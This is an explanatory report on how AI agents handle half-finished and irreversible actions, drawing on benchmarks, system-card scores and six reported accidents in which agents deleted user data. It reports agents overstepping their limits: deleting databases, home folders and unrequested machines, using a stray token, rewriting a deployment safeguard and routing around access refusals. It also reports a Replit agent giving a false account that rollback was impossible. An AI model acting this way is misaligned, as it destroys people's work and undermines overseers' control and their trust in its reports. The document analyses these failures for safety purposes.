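The harness could instead build the identifier from the content of the call, so that adding the same product to the same cart again produces the same identifier. The researchers calculated that this would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, but that it would also have matched legitimate writes in 30 cases. For example, an agent that clears the cart after the shop rejects an order has to add the same product again.

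### When the error message is misleading

After a crash, an agent sees a message that the block failed and may conclude that nothing happened. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents rely on such messages. They paused AppWorld agents right after a successful write and, in some runs, replaced the success message with a false report that the operation had failed and no data had changed. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

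The two models completed 49% of the tasks after the true message and 38% after the false one. On tasks where the write had added a row to a database, Claude added the row again in 51% of runs after the false message, compared with 4% after the true one. The difference between the two messages in how often GPT-5.5 repeated the request could be due to chance.

Claude could have found the row by reading the data back. It had some excuse for not checking, because the message stated that no data had changed. An ordinary crash message doesn't include that statement, so it may mislead agents less.

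### When every call works

A workflow can also end up half finished when every call succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid for a flight and has no hotel.

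Being good at recovery doesn't help much here, because the money is gone by the time the agent sees a problem. The agent needed to compare the prices before booking. That also depends on the tools, since the airline has to offer a price quote or a reservation that expires if nobody confirms it.

The paper lists eight ways a workflow can leave the world in an inconsistent state. In one, a company emails a job offer before the manager has approved it, and the manager then says no. Withdrawing the offer may not be enough if the candidate has already resigned from their old job. In another, an agent sends invitations naming a meeting room that a second branch of the same workflow later gives up.

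A transaction would prevent the half-booked trip if both bookings were in one database, but they are with separate companies. The researchers argue that no program on the agent's side can guarantee that several irreversible actions on different services either all happen or none do. The services themselves would have to cooperate, for instance by preparing both bookings and confirming them together. Otherwise, the agent can only choose a sensible order, such as booking the refundable hotel first.

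To choose that order, the agent has to know which actions it can reverse. Agents access many tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for describing tools. The protocol has labels for whether a tool only reads data, destroys data, is safe to repeat or affects outside systems, but none for how to cancel an action or get a quote first. In July 2026, the researchers collected the labels of 98,291 tools and found that only 3.1% were marked as destructive, although many tools only read data. A tool's written description may include more detail, so an agent planning for failure has to read it.

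### Edits that fail to apply

Programming agents routinely make partial changes because they edit files one at a time. To change a file, an agent typically supplies a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes three ways this can fail. The passage to find may not be in the file, often because of a small formatting difference. It may also appear in several places, or the replacement may be identical to the original.

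These failures are mostly harmless, since the file stays as it was and the agent can safely try again. Their main drawback is wasted effort. In one run, an agent using a small Devstral model tried to edit the same file 183 times without success, until it reached its spending limit.

This used to be a serious problem. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo had at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs, and a series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the classified unsuccessful runs. For newer models, *RepoLaunch* (2026) attributes less than 4% of failures to such loops. The drop is large, although the two papers used different tasks and classification methods.

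The number of failed edits depends a lot on the model, even when agents can name the function they want to replace instead of quoting its text. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 0.85 failed edits per task when it had to quote the text and 0.10 when it could name the function. The small Qwen3-8B averaged 14.2 and 12.0.

Successful edits can do more damage. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes agents that reach the correct code and then overwrite it or keep reworking it. The researchers saved intermediate versions and recovered five fixes identical to the human programmers' own. An agent could do this for itself with version control, software that stores earlier copies of a project. Saving a copy whenever the tests pass takes one command, but the agent has to run that command before it spoils the code.

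### Changes that reach only some of the files

A program can also break when every edit applies but the agent stops before changing everything it needs to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a bug whose fix required changes to three files. Claude Code and Codex each changed two. Claude Code's version passed all 12 tests that had failed before, and Codex's passed 10. But the two changed files now stored certain names in a new format while the third was still written for the old one, which caused new errors.

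In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a larger scale in 170 refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does. One task requires changes to 244 files of NASA's flight software. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks. In nine out of ten tasks, the human programmers' solutions changed at most about 20 files, while those of two models changed at most about 10. The agents often edited the central files correctly but did not update the tests, configuration files or dependent code.

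The size of the change doesn't fully explain this. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell as refactoring tasks got larger but rose slightly again for the largest ones, many of which were simple mass renamings. An agent can rename something everywhere with one search, but working out which other parts of a program implicitly rely on an old format is harder.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that have to happen in two or more separate code projects at once, perhaps the closest test to a migration. If one project starts sending data in a new format and the other can't read it, the system may be worse off than before. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51 of the 120 tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, it had finished the new function in at least one project but not in all.

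The researchers also read the runs to find out why. In 26 of the 69 failures, the agent didn't realise that one of the projects needed a change. In just two failures, it recognised the necessary work but didn't do it. In the other 41, it changed every project that needed changing, but at least one change was incomplete or wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a clearer example of stopping halfway. It planned changes to two projects early on, made 769 calls to the model while working on one, and never changed the other.

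Most of these agents stopped because they believed they had finished or because they had misunderstood the task, not because they ran into a failure they had neglected to plan for. Much the same precaution is useful in either case. The agent can list everything that depends on the old code before it starts, and go through the list at the end. Tests are a poor substitute, since the agent may write them with the same misunderstanding. In one of the failures, GPT-5.6 Sol made both projects exchange an error as plain text when the task required structured data, and its own tests used plain text too.

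An incomplete change may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project where an agent's fix passed all the tests for its own task and for the next one. Unlike the agent's fix, the human programmer's fix also gave part of the code a second name that could be used throughout the file. Later changes relied on that name, so they failed eight of ten tests when applied to the agent's version.

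### Picking up a half-finished job

Suppose the database migration stops after copying 60,000 of 100,000 rows, and a new session has to finish it. A careful agent checks which rows have arrived and copies only the rest. Starting again from the first row would create 60,000 duplicates, unless the new table rejects them. Apart from LIMBO's half-finished batches, measurements of agents resuming a migration are hard to find, but a few experiments have studied agents that inherit unfinished or damaged work.

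Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which models took over command-line tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, starting from the state it had left behind. On average, the models completed 26.3% of the original tasks from a clean start but 11.2% from the failed states. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score from a clean start but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery, despite a lower clean-start score of 20.2%.

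Part of the drop from 26.3% to 11.2% probably comes from harder tasks rather than from the difficulty of recovery. The researchers kept only the runs that failed, which removed the tasks GPT-4o mini could solve, presumably the easiest ones. If it had solved 10% of the tasks, for example, and the other models had solved all of those too, their average on the remaining tasks would have been about 18% even from a clean start. *ContinuityBench* avoids this problem by interrupting a run at a chosen point and comparing it with an uninterrupted run of the same task.

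Letta's other comparison is more reliable, because it varies only what the new agent knows about the failed attempt. The agents did best when they saw only the files left behind, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. So it seems better to hide the mistakes from the next agent.

Pakhomov and colleagues found that hiding a mistake can do harm if its effects remain. In a second experiment, agents filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had already made a wrong entry. When the researchers edited the record to show the agent making the right entry but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of the next few entries that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake that included the correct entry raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

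Most of that gain came from being told the answer, which a real agent wouldn't have. A note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect. The two studies are compatible, since a long record of failed commands may distract an agent and a false record may mislead it. For the migration, the most useful thing for the first session to leave behind might be a short, accurate log of which rows had arrived. The session would have to start writing that log before anything went wrong.

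An agent can also undo the half-finished change. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Even the strongest agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had a limited ability to restore an earlier state, and agents rarely tried unless explicitly prompted.

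## Do agents prepare before steps that cannot be undone?

Foresight should matter most just before a step that cannot be undone, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a database table cannot recover it, however skilled it is at fixing mistakes. But many actions are only partly reversible.

### Degrees of reversibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

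- Idempotent actions leave the outside world as it was, like reading a file. (Engineers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make up for them. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting unique data without a backup is an example.

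Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a similar scale with a fifth class, "hard to recover", for cases where recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They also have a stricter test for reversible actions, which they call "restorable". An action passes only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

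The table applies both sets of definitions to five common actions. Neither paper classifies all five itself.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Idempotent | No effect |
| Editing a file whose current version is saved in version control | Reversible | Restorable |
| Issuing a refund | Compensable while pending, irreversible once settled | Hard to recover if the customer has to return the money |
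| Emailing someone outside the company | Compensable | Irreversible |
| Deleting data without a backup | Irreversible | Irreversible |

The papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi point out that nobody can make the recipient forget the message. Which of them is right depends on the content, since a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked customer list.

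Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 62% as "no effect", 6% as "restorable" and 21% as "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The sample included all 31 "restorable" tools, and Sufi kept that label for only one and moved the other 30 to a more serious class. One reviewer with AI suggestions isn't an independent check, but the result suggests that people easily overestimate how much they can undo.

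### The same action in different settings

Such disagreements arise partly because a tool's name isn't enough to determine whether its effects are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an action and found that many worked only under certain conditions.

In Git, a version-control program, an agent can undo a saved version by stepping back one version. But if a colleague has saved another version in the meantime, stepping back removes the colleague's version from the history and leaves the agent's in place. An agent that creates a database table can also delete it, but if someone has since added a row, the deletion destroys that row. The database then looks the same as it did before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not reveal the loss.

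When the researchers restored a whole file from a backup, they erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included any. Merging the versions instead kept a later edit to a different paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged.

Closing a browser tab is also only sometimes reversible. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a box that allowed formatting.

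The researchers chose these small tests, which used invented files, to probe particular claims. The results are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The most useful result for planning involves a tool that changes database values. Each change became permanent before the tool replied, so a later rollback command could not undo it. Saving the old values first let the researchers put them back, which made an irreversible action restorable, as exporting the old table would in the migration example. Much of the preparation for a dangerous step consists of moving it to a safer class first.

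Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility" and that a better planner can't make an action easier to undo. That is true once the agent has acted, but before then a better planner can make a backup or leave any deletion until last. The researchers themselves recommend putting off irreversible steps.

They also propose a measure of how hard a task will be to adapt if the user changes the instructions halfway through:

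reversibility ratio = (idempotent and reversible tools) / (all tools available for the task)

An agent with ten tools, one of which deletes data irreversibly, has a ratio of 0.9. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least a tenth of its actions will be costly or impossible to undo. That inference holds only if the agent uses every tool equally often. In the migration, the agent may read data hundreds of times and delete a table once. The ratio also gives the deletion tool the same weight as every other tool, although deletion carries most of the risk.

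### Permission and preparation

An agent can mishandle an irreversible step by taking it without permission or, even with permission, by not preparing for it to go wrong. People often treat these as one problem, perhaps because many accidents involve both.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a case at the company. A user told an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

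The agent had no permission to touch those three machines, and it apparently did nothing to protect the unsaved work on them. These are separate problems, because the work would have been just as vulnerable if the user had given permission by naming exactly those machines. Copying everything first would have kept the work safe, but the agent would still have interrupted programs it had no right to stop.

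An agent can also remove a precaution that somebody else took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation, based on the company's internal work, in which a user asked for emergency changes to go live straight from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard allowed only code from the main branch to go live, so the agent rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy.

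OpenAI's tests mostly concern permission. In one, the agent meets a barrier it should respect, such as a refusal of access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The tests of broken tools described earlier usually reward an agent for finding another route, so an agent has to distinguish a broken tool from a barrier it should respect.

### What OpenAI's avoidance score counts

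OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists commands that can destroy data when Codex, the company's programming agent, runs them in response to simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch". One such command, "git reset --hard", returns a project's files to their last saved version. This does no harm if everything is already saved, but otherwise it erases any changes made since that version.

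OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a login page and, while it works, changes the colour of a button in the same file. The agent finds a change it didn't make and may undo it to tidy up.

To discourage this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the models' reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The company doesn't give a formula for the score, but the score is presumably the share of runs in which the user's work survives.

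The table combines scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) with those from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 cards.

| Model | Avoided destruction | Avoided it and finished the task | User's work preserved in cleanup | Perfect reversion in cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – | – |
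| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | – | – |

The score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 with GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 with GPT-5.3-Codex. thezvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that this still leaves 12% of cases. For the test, OpenAI deliberately plants user changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them, so agents presumably destroy work much less often in everyday use.

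Training may not explain the whole rise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training as before and a new instruction in the Codex program to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI later wrote that it had evaluated earlier models with extra prompting of this kind and had dropped it for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have scored lower partly because it lacked this prompting. OpenAI publishes no margins of error with these scores, so small differences between models could also be chance.

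An agent that does nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, so the combined score also requires the agent to finish the task. If both scores are shares of the same runs, GPT-5.6 Sol spared the user's work but didn't finish the task correctly in 39% of runs (0.83 − 0.44).

### Why avoidance isn't preparation

The avoidance score measures whether the user's work survived, not whether the agent tried to protect it. An agent that happens not to touch the user's file scores as well as one that notices the unsaved changes, copies them and works around them. An agent that copies the changes and then overwrites the originals probably fails the test, although it could restore them from the copy in seconds.

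The score also doesn't cover steps the user asked for. In the migration, the user wants the old table deleted. One agent deletes it immediately. Another exports it, checks that the export can be restored, and then deletes it. Both obey the user and destroy nothing they should have kept, but only the second has prepared for the new table turning out to be damaged.

None of the scores in the table counts backups, dry runs or inspections of what the agent is about to delete, though these should be easy to find in a log. For example, Git has a command that deletes untracked files, with an option to only list them. Anyone with the log could see whether the agent listed the files before deleting them.

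The two cleanup scores come closer to measuring preparation. In these cleanups, the agent has to remove its own changes at the end of a long session while leaving the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex had one of the best avoidance scores, at 0.88. But if the cleanup scores are shares of runs, it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cleanups and reverted its changes perfectly in 1%. A model can therefore leave the user's edits alone while it works and still delete them when it undoes its own.

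OpenAI trained later models on this too, by having them revert their own changes while protecting those of a simulated user. GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work in about half of the cleanups but rarely reverted its own changes perfectly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 on preserving the user's work and 0.52 on reverting its own changes perfectly. The results for GPT-5.6 don't include this test.

To undo only its own changes, an agent must know which changes it made. It could save a version of the project before it starts, which would be a contingency, or work backwards from its record of the session, which would be recovery without preparation. Either method can earn a perfect score, so GPT-5.5's improvement doesn't show that it learned to prepare.

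### Whether agents ask first

OpenAI does measure one kind of preparation, asking the user before a risky step. It gives its models a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and get approval. In tests with this policy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The general score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 since GPT-5.2 Thinking.

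These scores measure how well the models follow an instruction to ask, not whether they would ask without one. OpenAI ran a different test on GPT-6 Astra, both with and without the policy. Agents worked in realistic office software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. Every task could still be completed safely. The table shows how often things went wrong.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
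|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently ask before spending money, but often didn't unless told to. Even with the policy, it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases here, though it scored 0.98 for confirming transactions in the other test. The scores aren't directly comparable, but a model may follow the rule for obvious purchases and still miss it when the instructions are ambiguous.

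GPT-6 Astra did much better without the policy, so it depends less on having one. Its 0.0% rate of destructive actions can't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's avoidance score of 0.83, because the older test plants unsaved user edits in code and this one uses office software. OpenAI reports that on a similar internal test, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes, which include exposed information as well as deleted data, was 89% below Sol's and about 75% below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 caused such outcomes less than half as often as Sol.

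The improvement also appears in more ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and had a monitor flag behaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and GPT-6 Astra 34 times. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could make Astra look more careful than it is. The difference in flags remained after excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness.

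Asking interrupts the user, and OpenAI also tests for agents that ask unnecessarily to avoid doing the work. Waghmare and Sufi used 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks to estimate how often requests for approval would interrupt the user. A program that required approval for any action harder to undo than a restorable one, and for some messages sent after the agent had read data, would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run.

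Asking for approval also protects the user's work only if the user knows what the step would destroy. A user who has forgotten about unsaved work on a virtual machine will let the agent delete the machine and lose the work.

### Stopping to think

An agent that acts without pausing can't prepare, so researchers have also studied what happens inside a model before it takes a destructive action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened patterns of internal activity associated with particular emotions or traits. Strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration, or with being cautious and analytical, had the opposite effect. Even when researchers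 didn't intervene, patterns associated with positive emotions tended to be strong just before a destructive action.

This suggests that some destructive actions happen because the model doesn't stop to assess the risk. But a model that does less damage after deliberating may have prepared for the step, by checking its target or making a copy, or may have avoided it altogether.

Reasoning about a deletion doesn't always make an agent cautious either. When OpenAI tested how well a monitor could spot destructive behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, it found the behaviour easier to detect in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. In those cases, the agent had identified that it was about to remove something that was there before it started, and it went ahead anyway.

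## What do the reported accidents show?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose what went wrong and counted how often agents coped with it. Accidents are uncontrolled, but they put real data at risk and involve failures that nobody planted. Six accidents since July 2025 are documented well enough to work out, at least roughly, what the agent was supposed to do, what it got wrong, and whether anyone still had a copy of the data.

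### A folder that wasn't there

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, wanted to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder, according to Slashdot. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, describes what followed. The agent correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't detect the failure and started moving files.

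Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy data. Suppose an agent moves "notes.txt" to "project", but there is no folder called "project". The computer typically renames the file to "project" instead. Each later file moved the same way also becomes "project" and replaces the one before it, so only the last file is left. This fits *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, which reports that the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files and that attempts to reverse them failed.

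The agent could have listed the new folder before moving anything into it, which takes a second. It could also have copied the files and deleted the originals only after finding the copies. That would have saved the files even if the agent had never learned that the folder was missing.

The evidence for this case comes from Gupta's report, which relies partly on the agent's own explanation. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files were now in "an unknown location". A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* said this explanation didn't make sense. The commenter had a point, because overwritten files no longer exist in any location.

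### A deleted database and bad advice about recovery

In the same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform that provides a coding agent and hosts the finished app and its database. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to "freeze" the code, but it deleted the whole database.

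Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin's account isn't the only evidence for it. Masad wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from the production database, which holds the live data. The agent could have checked which database its command would change and how many records that database held, though it wouldn't have needed to check if it had obeyed the freeze.

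The agent's second mistake is more relevant to planning. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options.

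Replit's documentation could have corrected the agent. A passage quoted by The Stack states that a rollback includes "any database changes", so an agent that had looked up how to restore the database before touching it would have known that a rollback was possible. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said the company had backups. The agent's answer could have led a more trusting user to give up on data that could still be recovered.

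According to Fortune, Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes an accident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. A login problem led the agent to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The agent had searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

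The volume held the live data. Crane writes that one nine-second call deleted the production database and its backups, and that the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It could have tested that guess by looking up the volume's environment and service in Railway. Since nobody had asked it to delete anything, it could also have asked Crane.

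Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but no such period for deletions through its API, the interface for other software. The agent used the irreversible method, and may not have known that a reversible one existed.

The two accounts disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway did restore the data, which supports Abdelwahab on the most important point, that backups survived. But Crane still had no answer more than 30 hours after the deletion, and a backup is of little use to a business that has customers waiting and doesn't know the backup exists.

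They also disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token but concedes that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave a token more access than it needed. On both accounts, the agent had far more access than its task required.

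Railway has since given deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

### The wrong home folder

In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's Codex agent had deleted their data while running on GPT-5.6. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes what happened to the AI investor Matt Shumer. His agent was carrying out a cleanup task, and a second agent meant to review the work reportedly deleted most of the files in his home folder, where a Mac keeps a user's documents, photos and settings.

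In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that most had the same cause. On Macs and similar systems, $HOME stands for the location of the user's home folder. The model tried to make it stand for a temporary folder instead, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can reach) and no automatic review of its commands.

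For example, an agent might set $HOME to a temporary folder in one command, run some tests and later delete $HOME to tidy up. If the harness runs each command in a fresh session, the change is lost and $HOME means the real home folder again. Printing the value of $HOME before deleting it would show the mistake. Better still, the agent could give the temporary folder a name of its own, so that the delete command never refers to the home folder.

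The deletion command in Shumer's case doesn't put files in the trash, so recovery depends on whether the user has a backup on another disk or an online service.

OpenAI said that the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even without a sandbox. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company updated its documentation, steered users towards safer permission settings, added safeguards and promised a fuller analysis. Safer settings limit the damage from this mistake but don't make the agent more likely to check what it is about to delete.

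Sottiaux's explanation may not cover every report. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, published by it-daily, quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who said that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted an entire production database. Such databases usually run on a different computer, so deleting the user's home folder wouldn't affect them. Lemos's case is one person's report, and its cause is unclear.

Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes Claude explaining that a delete command from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had included "~/", which is shorthand for the home folder. Docker describes a case in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named "~". When it tried to delete that folder, the computer read the name as the shorthand and deleted the home folder instead.

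### A test copy full of pointers

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options. The fullest account is InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), which draws on reporting by the technology site TechRadar. As a precaution, the agent was to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

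The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but points to another location, and these pointed to the developer's live files. As the agent cleared out the mirror, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. It deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that this took 103 seconds.

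Windows marks junctions in an ordinary folder listing, so the agent could have seen them. It could also have counted the files first. If it had expected to delete about 7,300 files, a count of 55,550 would have been a good reason to stop.

Both of the developer's safeguards failed in the same deletion. The mirror was supposed to keep the tests away from the live files but was connected to them. The project also used Git, the version-control program, but the agent deleted the stored contents of earlier versions along with everything else. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup, which would have helped here.

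After the deletion, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This is a counterexample to Abdelwahab's claim that agents lack the instinct to stop and ask for help after a mistake. Warning the developer was good behaviour, but it came too late to save much.

All of this comes from one Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar rightly wrote that the deletion had "allegedly" happened, although the precise numbers make the story sound well documented. The mechanism is at least plausible, because yurukusa, who makes a safety tool for Claude Code, lists an earlier case in which Claude followed a junction and deleted a user's entire folder.

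### Page numbers and a year of lectures

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old constitutional law notes and went to lunch. *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (Sina, 2026) reports that he returned to find Claude had deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the accident to 4 November 2026.

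It is harder to say which assumption failed here. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the agent wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," but carelessness isn't a cause that anyone can check. The agent may have deleted the old files because it wrongly thought it had saved the new ones, or it may have cleaned up a folder it mistook for its own. In either case, copying the folder first would have protected the notes, and copying a few hundred pages of text takes only a moment.

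Baude got everything back from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files. When someone deletes a file on their computer, a service like Dropbox normally deletes the online copy too, so a synchronised copy without version history would have been lost. The earlier versions survived because they were stored where Claude couldn't reach them.

The main evidence for the accident is Baude's own account. The account is more credible because Baude is a named person describing a personal loss, and also reported the happy ending, which makes the story less dramatic.

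### Which accidents were failures of foresight?

Most of the six accidents had more than one cause, according to the table. Its last column shows whether the agent could have avoided the damage with a quick check.

| Accident | Broke an instruction? | More access than the job needed? | Weak systems around the agent? | Would a quick check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | No | No | Possibly, if the error never reached the model | Yes |
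| Replit | Yes, the freeze | Yes, to live data | Yes, development work could change live data | Unclear |
| PocketOS | Yes, according to Crane | Yes, through the token | Yes, instant deletion through the API | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 home folders | Not on purpose | Yes, full access | Yes, no sandbox | Yes |
| 48,000 files | Yes, by accident | Yes, through the junctions | Yes, no remote backup | Yes |
| Baude's notes | It went beyond the request | Probably | No, Dropbox kept old versions | Probably |

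Disobedience is a different problem from lack of foresight. An agent that did exactly what people told it, but never considered that an action might go wrong, would have left Lemkin's database alone during the freeze. It also wouldn't have deleted the volume at PocketOS, because nobody had asked it to. But it could still have lost Gupta's files, Shumer's home folder and the 48,000 live files, because in those cases the agent was apparently trying to do its job. The developer with the mirror had already told the agent to leave the originals alone, and repeating the instruction more forcefully wouldn't have helped it understand what a junction was.

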